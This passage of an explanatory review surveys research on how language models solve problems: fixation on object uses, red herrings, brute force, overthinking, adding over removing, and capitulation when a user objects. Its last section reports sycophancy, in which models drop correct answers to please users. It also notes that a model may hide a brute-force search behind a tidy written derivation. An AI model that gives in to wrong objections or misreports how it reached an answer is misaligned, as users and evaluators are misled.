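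People did better than GPT-4 mainly because it rarely recognised that a problem had no solution. On average, people were slightly worse at finding working solutions, and Tian and colleagues suggest that functional fixedness may have held them back. That is possible, but some problems also required specialist knowledge. For a problem about protecting flowers from aphids, one participant replied that they didn't know how to repel aphids, while GPT-4 suggested soaking crushed garlic in water.

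People tended either to solve a problem completely or to fail completely, while GPT-4's answers were more often partly right or inefficient. The researchers sorted the errors in 200 of GPT-4's unworkable solutions:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible use of an object | 42.4% | stapling tape onto broken glasses |
| Steps that are unnecessary or defeat the purpose | 17.7% | cutting up a quilt so that it packs smaller |
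| Objects that aren't available | 16.9% | |
| Mistakes about space | 10.8% | putting a shoe box inside a DVD case |
| Ignoring a stated restriction | 9.5% | |

In the most common error, GPT-4 readily thought of a new use for an object, such as the stapler, but got the physics wrong. This is almost the opposite of functional fixedness, in which a solver doesn't think of the new use. However, a fixated solver might also declare a problem impossible, and this sample can't show how often GPT-4 did that because it contained only proposed solutions.

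*MacGyver* also provides some evidence about needless effort, because the raters separated efficient solutions from roundabout ones. Only 18.9 percent of GPT-4's answers to the solvable problems were efficient, and 37.5 percent were unworkable. The rest either worked inefficiently or wrongly called the problem unsolvable. In one problem, a hotel guest wants to heat a leftover pizza without letting the iron touch it. GPT-4 wrapped the pizza in foil, boiled a kettle and used the steam. A human participant wrapped it in foil and ironed it. Attachment to normal uses is a poor explanation for why GPT-4 missed the simpler route here, because it was using the kettle in an unusual way.

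Two prompting strategies helped GPT-4 on another 180 solvable problems. In one, the model checked whether each step of its solution was physically possible and revised the solution until it found nothing to change. This reduced unworkable answers by 9.7 percentage points and raised efficient ones by 2.2. In the other, the model listed what each object could do before planning any steps, which reduced unworkable answers by 4.3 points and raised efficient ones by 6.5. The smaller gains amount to only a handful of problems, but the pattern makes sense because checking removes bad steps and listing brings up alternatives. Claude 2 and Llama 2 didn't benefit from checking.

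*AGC-Bench* (2026), a collection of creativity tests, still uses these problems. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave 100 of them to GPT-4.1-mini and had GPT-5.2 score the answers from 1 to 5. Telling the model to break each object into parts and work out its properties raised the feasibility score only from 3.44 to 3.52, and the answers became less creative.

Qian and colleagues built a test of about 14,000 tasks in which a model has to choose an object and identify the part and property that make it work. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp. The ten models they tested often chose a plausible object, but performance fell by more than 60 percent when they also had to get the part and property right. Qwen3-32B found new uses for objects better than the GPT-5 models, which are stronger at logical reasoning. These results suggest gaps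 in physical knowledge more than fixation. Fixation would explain why the models also did worse on rarer uses, but so would the scarcity of text about those uses.

### Choosing a substitute tool

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, came closer to a control by changing how they presented the objects. In each of their 20 new tasks, the usual tool was missing and the solver had to choose from four substitutes. To take a hot cake out of the oven without mitts, for example, the solver could use a beach towel, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat or a balloon. The towel is the right choice, although the lid and the hat are more closely associated with kitchens. In other versions, solvers chose from nine written options or from pictures of the original four.

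| Solver | Four words | Nine words | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% | not tested |

When the prompt told GPT-4o to evaluate each object separately, its score on the four written options rose to 86.0 percent, close to the human score. With the extra options, people's scores fell by about 9 points and those of the three models in the table fell by 10 or 11, which is little evidence that association misleads these models more than people. The score of an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, fell by almost 19 points. With pictures, scores changed little for people and GPT-4o, but Claude's fell by 28 points, possibly because it recognised the pictures less well. A picture of a towel also doesn't show the towel in its usual role, so this version can't measure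 fixation the way a full and an empty box can.

The models' explanations suggest different causes for equally bad scores. When the task was to carry water without a glass, GPT-3.5 chose the right object, a swimming cap, only 10 percent of the time. In one answer it rejected the cap as "designed to keep water out rather than hold it in". That looks like fixation on normal use, because the answer names the property that makes the cap suitable. GPT-4o chose the cap every time. But both models did very poorly when the task was to cut a cucumber into cubes and the right choice was a ruler, which 80 percent of people chose. Both considered the ruler and rejected it as too blunt, apparently because they had not learned that a thin, hard edge will go through soft food. These diagnoses are tentative, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

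### Red herrings on a quiz wall

Words, like objects, can mislead a solver. Psychologists study this with the Remote Associates Test, in which participants find a word that links three others, such as "match" for "tennis", "same" and "head". In some experiments, participants first see wrong answers or misleading words, which then come to mind more easily and block the right answer. The quiz show *Only Connect* has a similar effect without showing these words beforehand, because the puzzle itself contains them.

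In the show, contestants sort sixteen clues into four groups of four. This smaller, invented wall has nine clues and three groups:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | Tin | Serena |
| Venus | Twix | Iron |
| Martina | Mercury | Snickers |

On this wall of nine words, the solver has to put Mercury with two metals, Mars with two chocolate bars and Venus with two tennis champions. Most people will first notice that Mercury, Mars and Venus are planets, but grouping them leaves three pairs, which can't form two groups of three. All three words do name planets, so only the other six show that the grouping is wrong.

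*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* used 494 walls from the show as its main test. To find out how much the red herrings mattered, the researchers also made two easier sets. In one they swapped groups between walls at random, which broke up most of the deliberate traps. In the other they built new walls from a dictionary database, using synonyms and members of plain categories, with no red herrings at all. These are the results without worked examples in the prompt:

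| Solver and walls | Walls solved | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants, original walls | 285 | 1,405 |
| GPT-4, original walls | 6 | 239 |
| GPT-4, groups swapped at random | 59 | 595 |
| GPT-4, no red herrings | 471 | 1,926 |

Fixation may not explain all of the jump from 6 walls to 471, because the last set also removed the need to know about British radio presenters and snooker players. The swapped walls are a better control because they contain the same groups as the originals. GPT-4 found 30 percent of the groups in the swapped walls, compared with 12 percent in the originals, so the red herrings clearly did some harm. Gaps in knowledge probably explain many of the 70 percent it still missed after most of the red herrings were gone. Nobody tested people on the swapped walls, so it's unclear whether the red herrings hurt GPT-4 more than they hurt the contestants.

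Worked examples barely helped GPT-4 on the original walls and made its results much worse on the walls without red herrings. With three examples, it solved 279 of the walls without red herrings, down from 471. GPT-3.5 improved with examples on those walls. If the examples were tricky walls from the show, they may have led GPT-4 to look for clever connections where plain ones would do, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

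### Newer models and harder connections

GPT-4's results on the walls date from 2023, and models have since become much better at puzzles that depend on unexpected connections. *CRESOWLVE* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,061 questions from the Russian quiz *What? Where? When?*, in which a team of six has a minute to agree on an answer. The questions require both general knowledge and a non-obvious connection between facts. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the official ones.

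| Model and reasoning effort | Correct in English | Correct in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 76.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 53.5% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium | 52.2% | 67.3% |
| GLM-5, adaptive | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.4, none | 21.0% | 26.5% |

Reasoning helped a lot here, unlike on the altered puzzles in ReasoningTrap. Some of the higher Russian scores may come from memory, since the questions have been online for years and the researchers found signs that Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised some of them. There is no human score for comparison. The researchers note that expert teams answered every question at least once, but that doesn't show how often a typical team would succeed.

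All the models also did worse on these questions than on factual ones from the same quiz, even after the researchers balanced the two sets for difficulty. In English the gap ranged from 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 17 for Mistral Large 3. Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that the models often have the facts but fail to connect them. This is a reasonable reading, but a solver can fail to make the right connection without being fixated on a wrong one.

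Two of the error categories are closer to fixation. In "incorrect concept anchoring", a model settles on a wrong idea early and interprets the clues to fit it, which GPT-5.4 did unusually often. In "overthinking", a model finds the right idea and then replaces it. The researchers defined these categories by reading 150 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash and then labelled the other errors automatically, so the exact share of errors in each category is somewhat uncertain.

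Early ideas also constrain later ones when a model brainstorms, as they do with people. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) found this in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* by asking GPT-4o for ten fitness products, one at a time, with its earlier ideas still in the conversation. If the first product is a device that tracks progress, for example, many of the later ones may also have sensors and an app. They repeated the study with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. It helped to have the model write ten short titles, revise them to be more different, and only then describe the products. Like the *MacGyver* strategy of listing possible uses before planning, this delays the point at which the model commits to one idea.

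### Trying every case

Brainteasers give more direct evidence about long methods, because many have both a short solution that depends on an insight and a long one that tries every possibility. Han, Xia and colleagues (*Creativity or Brute Force*, 2025), a different group from the Han and colleagues of the A-not-B test, collected 242 mathematical and 236 logic puzzles from among the hardest on a puzzle website. They used OpenAI's o3 to classify whether each model's solution and the website's relied on brute force.

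In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. The opening clues imply that Sandy has five-sevenths as much as Sue. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount. With an ordinary prompt, o3 worked out the ratio and checked possible values until one fitted. More than 140,000 pairs of amounts within the limit have that ratio.

The insight is to write the movement of the digit as algebra. If Sue's amount has n digits, with first digit d and the remaining digits forming the number R, then Sue has d × 10ⁿ⁻¹ + R and Sandy has 10R + d. Putting these into the ratio gives

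65R = d × (5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7).

The left side is a multiple of 5, but the bracket isn't, so d must be 5. That leaves 13R = 5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7, with only a few values of n to try. n = 6 works, giving R = 38,461, so Sue has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615. The model found this method when the prompt told it to avoid brute force.

The table shows how often a model used brute force on puzzles whose published solutions did not use it. The strict prompt said that unnecessary brute force would receive no credit. The last of the three columns for each subject shows the results with a hint about the puzzle added.

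| Model | Maths, ordinary prompt | Maths, strict prompt | Maths, strict prompt and hint | Logic, ordinary prompt | Logic, strict prompt | Logic, strict prompt and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.2% | 28.4% | 25.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 12.6% | 10.0% | 15.7% | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 13.7% | 12.4% | 8.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.5% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 15.9% | 10.5% | 5.1% |

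The strict prompt more than halved o3's rate of brute force in mathematics without lowering its accuracy, which was 79.6 percent with both prompts. This suggests o3 could often find a cleverer method but didn't use it by default. But the prompt may have changed only what o3 wrote down, since a model can search through cases in its hidden reasoning and then present a tidy derivation. The judge saw the finished answer, so the true rates of brute force could be higher.

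Han and colleagues argue that models resort to brute force when they can't grasp the insight a puzzle requires. Their evidence is that models used brute force more on puzzles whose published solution they couldn't summarise properly, but their figures show this only in some cases. With the ordinary mathematics prompt, DeepSeek R1 used brute force on 20 percent of the puzzles whether or not it could summarise the solution, and o3 used it slightly more often when it could.

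People also sometimes use brute force where a model doesn't. In 7.5 percent of the mathematical puzzles, the published solution relied on it and o3's did not. The overall rates in mathematics were close, at 13 percent for o3 and 11 percent for the published solutions, but on the logic puzzles o3's rate was about twice the human one. Brute force doesn't always make an answer longer, either. On the 30 hardest mathematical puzzles, after a few exclusions, o3's solutions averaged 7.7 steps and the published ones 7.8, while DeepSeek V3's averaged 12.4. A computer can also check thousands of cases far more easily than a person can, so brute force can be a sensible choice when the number of cases is small enough.

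## Why models write and build more than a problem needs

A model may give a long answer to a simple problem even when nothing in the conversation has taught it a long method. This general tendency to elaborate is easy to confuse with a set effect. In the invented water-jar results given earlier, the model used the long method on 60 percent of the critical problems before practice and 75 percent after it, so only the 15-point increase is a context-induced set effect.

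Ruling out a set induced by training is harder, because starting a fresh conversation doesn't change the model's weights. The best clue is how widely the behaviour occurs. A habit tied to one kind of problem should appear mainly on that kind, while a general tendency should also appear on easy sums, summaries and Lego towers.

Long text and long methods also need separate measures. Studies of reasoning models mostly measure the amount of text, while studies of adding and removing look at the solution itself.

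### Reasoning past the answer

In an early study, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), Chen, Xu and colleagues asked models to add 2 and 3. Reasoning models like OpenAI's o1, which was then new, used far more tokens than ordinary models. Chen and colleagues called this overthinking, meaning a lot of computation on a simple problem for very little benefit. A set effect probably doesn't explain this, since there is no well-known elaborate way to add 2 and 3. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) looked for the same waste on simple questions outside mathematics and science.

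More recent studies measure how much of the reasoning comes after the answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41 to 52 percent of the tokens from five reasoning models came after the model had settled on its final answer. The models used these tokens mostly to check, rephrase or re-derive that answer. Calling all of this redundant is a little unfair, because a check that confirms an answer looks unnecessary only after it has been done.

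Extra reasoning does more harm if it turns right answers into wrong ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested R1-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, under different token limits.

| Token limit | Correct | Right-to-wrong changes for each wrong-to-right change |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| 6,000 | 52.5% | 0.74 |
| 8,000 | 54.8% | 0.93 |
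| 10,000 | 55.6% | 1.18 |
| 12,000 | 54.9% | 1.67 |
| 16,000 | 53.1% | 2.84 |

These figures show mainly a benefit, although the title emphasises the harm. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens and then fell by 2.5, which is about five questions. The last column is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures, because at 10,000 tokens more answers supposedly went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, yet accuracy was slightly higher than at 8,000.

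*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), from October, reports larger losses. The researchers estimated the accuracy of six models at successive stages of their reasoning. Depending on the model, 41 to 74 percent of the reasoning came after accuracy peaked, and the final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak. The loss was 1.8 points on a mathematics benchmark and 17.0 points on GPQA.

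Some of this loss is probably an artefact of picking the highest of several noisy estimates. As an invented example, suppose a model's true chance of being right stays at 70 percent throughout, and an experimenter estimates it at ten points, with eight independent tries at each. The highest estimate will average about 92 percent, so accuracy will seem to fall by 22 percentage points even though it hasn't changed. A safer observation from the study is that early reasoning improved accuracy more often than it lowered it, while later reasoning mostly made no difference.

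An experiment that shortens a model's reasoning gives better evidence than one that only measures its length. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) made a small model less likely to produce certain words that tend to accompany overthinking. Averaged over five benchmarks, this shortened the model's reasoning by 9 percent and raised its accuracy from 48.5 to 50.7 percent. In a version with compressed weights, which wrote more to begin with, it shortened the reasoning by 23 percent and raised accuracy from 37.8 to 39.7 percent. Penalising random words had no such effect. At least in this model, some of the reasoning contributed nothing to the answers.

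In *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, reasoning models did better than other models but typically wrote more on the questions they got wrong. Hard questions probably cause both the length and the errors, so this pattern doesn't show that length causes errors. For the same reason, *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) leaves open whether shortening a model's reasoning is enough to make it more reliable.

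Writing more can lead a model to a shorter method. In an example from Zhuang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was working through 3,456 + 7,891 − 7,889 step by step when it wrote that the last two numbers differ by 2. A strict token limit would have prevented some such discoveries, and the limits in ReasoningTrap lowered accuracy on the original problems while raising it on the altered ones.

### Rewards that ignore length

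One possible cause is the way developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning behind the correct ones more likely. If only correctness counts, another thousand tokens of checking are worthwhile whenever they improve the chance of a right answer at all. A developer could charge for length instead:

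reward = (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) − c × (number of tokens),

where c is the charge per token. More reasoning then pays only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than c times the number of extra tokens.

In the GPQA results above, the best token limit is 10,000 when there is no penalty for length. With a penalty of one percentage point for every 2,000 tokens, the best limit is 8,000, because the next 2,000 tokens add only 0.8 points. A penalty could do harm, though, if it were high enough to discourage useful checks on hard problems.

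This account explains why useless checking survives training, since it doesn't lower the reward. It explains less well why reasoning gets longer, because useless tokens don't raise the reward either. For reasoning to grow, some checks must catch mistakes, and the model may then apply the same checking to problems that don't need it. A reward for correct answers also doesn't explain why reasoning continues past the point where accuracy starts to fall.

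*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) reports how output length changes during training. The researchers gave the same 500 mathematics problems to three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, saved after successive stages of training.

| Latest stage of training | Correct | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 94.5% | 2,671 |
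| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 93.5% | 3,051 |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.2% | 3,664 |

The reasoning grew by 37 percent over the last two stages, while accuracy rose by 0.7 points, or between three and four problems. This is consistent with rewards that don't penalize length. However, the model already used 2,671 tokens after imitation alone, before any reward for correct answers. A version of Olmo 3 trained to answer directly used 925 tokens and got 91.2 percent right. Most of the extra length therefore seems to come from imitating long solutions. Those solutions may have come from other reasoning models, in which case rewards could still be an indirect cause.

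Judges who prefer longer answers are another possible cause. Developers often train models on comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. If judges mistake length for thoroughness, training will favour length even when the extra text adds nothing. Song and colleagues argue more generally that training on human ratings amplifies the raters' biases. They also list verbosity among the features of a prompt that can derail a model's reasoning, which matters when a model is given two answers to compare.

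This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how strongly judges prefer length. Olmo's second stage, which used comparisons, fits it fairly well, since reasoning grew by 380 tokens while accuracy fell by a point. But the preferred answers could have differed from the rejected ones in many ways other than length. A direct test would give a judge two copies of the same correct answer, one padded with repetition, and swap their order half the time. A judge who picked the padded copy in well over half of the comparisons would be rewarding length itself.

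### The first word of a solution

Reasoning training can also reduce the variety of a model's solutions. Researchers detect this by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems on half of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 50 percent and its pass@8 is 99.6 percent. If training makes it solve seven of the problems every time and the other three never, pass@1 rises to 70 percent, but pass@8 falls to 70 percent because the model can no longer solve three problems that it used to be able to solve.

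*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) traces this loss to "forks in the road", points where a solver has several reasonable ways to continue and no information about which will work. Training solutions usually show only the successful choice and don't explain it, so a model may learn to choose confidently based on irrelevant details.

They tested the idea with chains of simple equations. This is a short, invented example:

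s = 4; t = s + 3; u = t + 5; z = u + 2; v = s + 6; w = v + 1; y = w + 8. What is y?

A solver who starts from s can continue to t or v, but only v leads to y, which is 19. A training solution that starts with v gives no reason for that choice. If the solution works backwards from y, each step follows from the one before, because y depends on w, w on v, and v on s.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two small models on solutions to longer chains of this kind. With backward solutions, both soon got nearly everything right, whether they had one attempt or many. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k rose at first and then fell as training continued. The models also became highly confident in their choice of branch, even when it was wrong. When the forward solutions included a sentence explaining the first choice, pass@k no longer fell, so the direction of the reasoning did not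 cause the decline.

In larger models, the first word of a solution can determine whether the model reasons at length or answers directly. Nguyen and colleagues took models already trained on a mix of direct solutions and solutions full of second thoughts, and made them begin with a particular word. "Okay" and "Alright" led to long reasoning with frequent checking, while "To" usually led to a short, direct solution. Changing only the first word changed response length by a factor of up to 5.8 and accuracy by up to 20 percent.

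A model's style of answering can be a poor match for the problem. A small Qwen model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when its answer began with "The". When its answer began with "Okay", it went back and forth for several paragraphs and settled on Thessaloniki. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed the longer style to add 66 and 50 in base 7, where each column carries at 7 instead of 10. It answered 116 by default and gave the correct answer, 146, when it began with "Okay".

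By default, the models tended to reason at length about capitals, which lowered accuracy, and to answer base 7 problems directly, when more checking would have helped. Loss of variety therefore explains why a model might use an unsuitable amount of reasoning. It would explain why a model usually uses too much only if the training solutions also contained more long reasoning than the problems need.

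This is close to a training-induced set, since the model can produce the better style but doesn't. The alternatives also seem to survive training. When the researchers made small models begin with a word picked at random from their eight most likely opening words, pass@k recovered much of its loss. Simply making the models' word choices more random worked less well, though in the better of the two settings they tried, the difference was at most a few points by the end of training. The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion weights, so the opening word may matter less in the largest current models.

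### Adding instead of removing

Models might also build too much because they prefer adding things to removing them, as people often do. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the human preference in eight experiments, one of which used a small Lego structure.

The structure has a flat roof that rests on a single block at one corner of a wide pillar, with a toy figure standing below. The participant must make the roof strong enough to hold a real brick above the figure. A successful repair earns a dollar, and each added piece costs ten cents. Most people's first idea is to put three more blocks under the roof, which leaves them with 70 cents. Removing the single block is better, because the roof then lies flat on the pillar and the participant keeps the whole dollar.

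According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, 40 of 98 people removed the block. When the instructions mentioned that removing pieces was free, 60 of 99 did. Adams told UVA Today, a University of Virginia news service, that when asked, people in both groups already knew removal was free. The reminder therefore gave them no new information and probably helped by bringing removal to mind. It may also have hinted at the answer the experimenters wanted.

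In another experiment, 73 of 94 people made a grid symmetrical by adding squares and only 18 by removing them. In a version where removing squares was the better solution, practice made people more likely to do so, whereas practice with Luchins's jars had the opposite effect. That makes sense because the long method worked on all of his practice problems, while repeated attempts at the grid gave people more chances to notice that adding was a poor choice.

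The preference for adding is not universal, and the test materials may have exaggerated it. *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* points out that the toy figure draws attention to the front of the structure, where a person can only add blocks. A 2024 replication, *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, found no such preference among adults in a neutral version of the grid task. Its Lego results showed a preference only when the researchers counted people who both added and removed pieces as adders.

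In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) gave language models tasks of this kind, each in a fresh conversation. One task was to make two Lego towers, of five and four bricks, the same height with the fewest pieces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 answers, and GPT-3.5 added one in 76 percent of its valid answers. Llama 3.1 70B removed a brick 98 percent of the time.

Adding a brick isn't clearly a mistake here, since both solutions move one brick. The same goes for turning "abb" into a palindrome, where a model can add an "a" to get "abba" or remove one to get "bb". The three models that tried this added a letter at least 97 percent of the time. These tasks show a preference between equally simple solutions, which is different from missing a simpler one.

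The other tasks gave mixed results. When asked to change a sandwich recipe that included banana, chocolate or pineapple, Llama only removed the odd ingredient every time, while GPT-3.5 often removed it and added something else. When asked to improve their own summaries of a text, GPT-3.5 shortened them 98 percent of the time and Claude 59 percent, while Mistral 7B usually made them longer. Santagata and De Nobili told the models to imagine being "a regular person" in a scientific study, so the models may have been imitating people when they made some of the additions.

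Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* by giving people and models the same two tasks. One was to make a 4-by-4 grid symmetrical with as few changes as possible. The other was to edit a summary so that its length fell outside a forbidden range. In half the cases, adding and removing took the same amount of work, and in the other half removing took less. The table shows how often each solver added squares or words.

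| Task | Solver | Added, equal work | Added, removing took less work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | People, first study | 65.7% | 29.2% |
| Grid | GPT-4, first study | 54.1% | 69.4% |
| Grid | People, second study | 69.1% | 40.3% |
| Grid | GPT-4o, second study | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Summary | People, first study | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| Summary | GPT-4, first study | 77.6% | 90.6% |
| Summary | People, second study | 62.5% | 49.6% |
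| Summary | GPT-4o, second study | 98.9% | 94.1% |

When removing was easier than adding, people added much less often, GPT-4o barely changed, and GPT-4 added more often. Across all tasks in the first study, people added in 57.0 percent of cases and GPT-4 in 70.7 percent. In the second study, people added in 54.2 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 96.2 percent.

Some of these rates are hard to interpret because many of the models' answers were wrong. GPT-4 almost never produced a symmetrical grid. In the summary task, over 90 percent of GPT-4o's edits fell inside the forbidden range, so most of its "additions" were fewer than 18 words. A model that counts words badly and happens to write slightly too much would produce the same result.

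GPT-4o's grids are better evidence, because about two-thirds of them were correct. Among correct answers where removing squares would have taken less work, GPT-4o added squares in 94.8 percent, compared with 28.6 percent for people. The human figure comes from a selected group, because the researchers had to exclude well over half of people's answers to this task. The gap is still too wide to dismiss, and it reflects missed simpler solutions rather than wordiness.

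One possible explanation is a bias towards adding in the training text. Uhler and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Winter and colleagues, which found that words such as "add" and "more" are more common in English than "subtract" and "less", and that verbs of improvement are more closely linked to adding. GPT-3 predicted "adding" more often than "removing" after such verbs. In a response to the researchers, it also wrote that adding something "usually makes it better", according to the University of Birmingham's *English language pushes everyone*.

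As this predicts, GPT-4 lengthened more summaries when told to "improve" them (96.5 percent) than when told to "edit" them (76.5 percent). In the grid task, however, it made no clear difference whether the instructions said "change" or "improve". English usage also can't explain why Llama 3.1 70B removed the brick when other models, presumably trained on much of the same English text, added one. Later training may account for the difference, but the experiments didn't test that. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. If current models have a similar preference, they could add code where deleting some would be better.

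### Surrounding text that shortens the reasoning

Models don't elaborate equally in every setting. Rodionov and colleagues gave five reasoning models the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, and after an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation. These are the results on GPQA Diamond, with the average number of reasoning tokens in the last three columns:

| Model | Correct, alone | Correct, after Shakespeare | Correct, after another problem | Tokens, alone | Tokens, after Shakespeare | Tokens, after another problem |
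|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% | 82.1% | 83.8% | 12,364 | 6,939 | 4,722 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% | 82.6% | 78.5% | 3,638 | 2,047 | 1,353 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% | 57.6% | 72.5% | 10,762 | 3,711 | 4,476 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.7% | 12,927 | 10,922 | 3,334 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% | 78.0% | 73.2% | 11,121 | 7,619 | 4,669 |

Every model reasoned less when other text came first, by up to 74 percent. There were a few exceptions elsewhere. On olympiad mathematics problems, Kimi K2 wrote slightly more after an earlier problem than without one, and the version of Olmo 3 trained to answer directly gave longer answers in every condition with added text.

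The models mostly cut the checking that follows an answer. On a set of easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B used 12 percent fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer when the Shakespeare passage came before the problem, and 36 percent fewer after that answer. To test whether the added text itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was nearly finished, removed its last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 more. With only the problem in the prompt, the model finished its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21 percent of the time. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text before the problem, it finished 46 percent of the time and wrote "wait" and "alternatively" less often. The irrelevant text must have caused the difference, because the reasoning up to the cut was identical.

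These results help show how much of the usual checking is wasted. After an earlier problem, Gemini 3 Flash used about a quarter of its normal reasoning on GPQA and lost less than one point of accuracy, so most of what it normally writes there seems unnecessary. Kimi K2, however, lost 8 points when it cut its reasoning by more than half. But shorter reasoning may not be the only cause of such losses. gpt-oss-120b wrote similar amounts in both conditions with added text, but its accuracy was 15 points lower when that text was Shakespeare.

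The finding also complicates experiments on context-induced sets. Seeing five solved jar problems would probably shorten a model's reasoning about the sixth, whatever method the solutions used, and so make it less likely to notice a shorter solution. The control run with five mixed problems, described earlier, would help separate this effect from the habit itself.

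## What models do when a user objects

A user who gets 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 from a model may point out that 23 − 3 also gives 20. The model may well agree, but its agreement is informative only if it would have rejected a bad suggestion. A model that overlooked the simple answer might not recognise a bad one either.

Capitulation means dropping an answer because a user objects, whether or not the objection is right. It is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what a user seems to believe.

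### The basic experiment

A researcher asks the model a question with a known answer, objects to the reply, lets the model answer again, and compares the two answers. The objection may express only doubt ("Are you sure?"), name a different answer, or give a reason.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In the human judgements that developers use for training, they found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. Because training on such judgements would reward agreement, Sharma and colleagues think the judgements are probably part of the cause.

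In the FlipFlop experiment, described in *Are You Sure?* (2023), Philippe Laban and colleagues objected to models' answers. Their objections ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that the user had a PhD in linguistics and disagreed. They left out tasks on which a model barely beat random guessing, since it had little accuracy to lose. Models changed an average of 46 percent of their answers after a bare "are you sure?", across ten models and seven tasks, according to the summary in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

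A rate like this doesn't show whether the changes were for the better. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) therefore counted changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, using questions in mathematics and medicine. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), models changed their answers in about 58 percent of cases, mostly from wrong to right.

Most of the changes a model makes after objections can be improvements even if the model doesn't judge whether the objections are right. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions wrong at first (the numbers are invented). The user argues for the right answer on those 70 and for a wrong answer on the other 30, and the model gives in half the time in both cases. It then corrects 35 answers and spoils 15, although it is no more likely to accept a good correction than a bad one. To detect this, a researcher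 has to divide the corrected answers by the number that were wrong at first, and the spoiled answers by the number that were right.

The reasons a user gives can also mislead a model. Fanous and colleagues found that simple objections produced the most changes from wrong to right answers, while objections with citations produced the most from right to wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) includes instructions for writing objections with citations. A model invents a convincing source, with a made-up author and abstract, that supports a wrong answer if the first answer was right and the right answer if it was wrong. Because the source is fake in both cases, the model under test can tell whether the objection is correct only by checking the answer itself.

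### Corrections and capitulations counted separately

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both kinds of change in four small open models. The model first chose one of four options, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a reply of limited length before giving its final choice. These are some of the results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and ARC, a set of school science questions:

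| Model and questions | Token limit | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

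With room for a full reply, the Qwen models corrected far more of their wrong answers, while the share of right answers they dropped changed much less. Whether an objection helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k,

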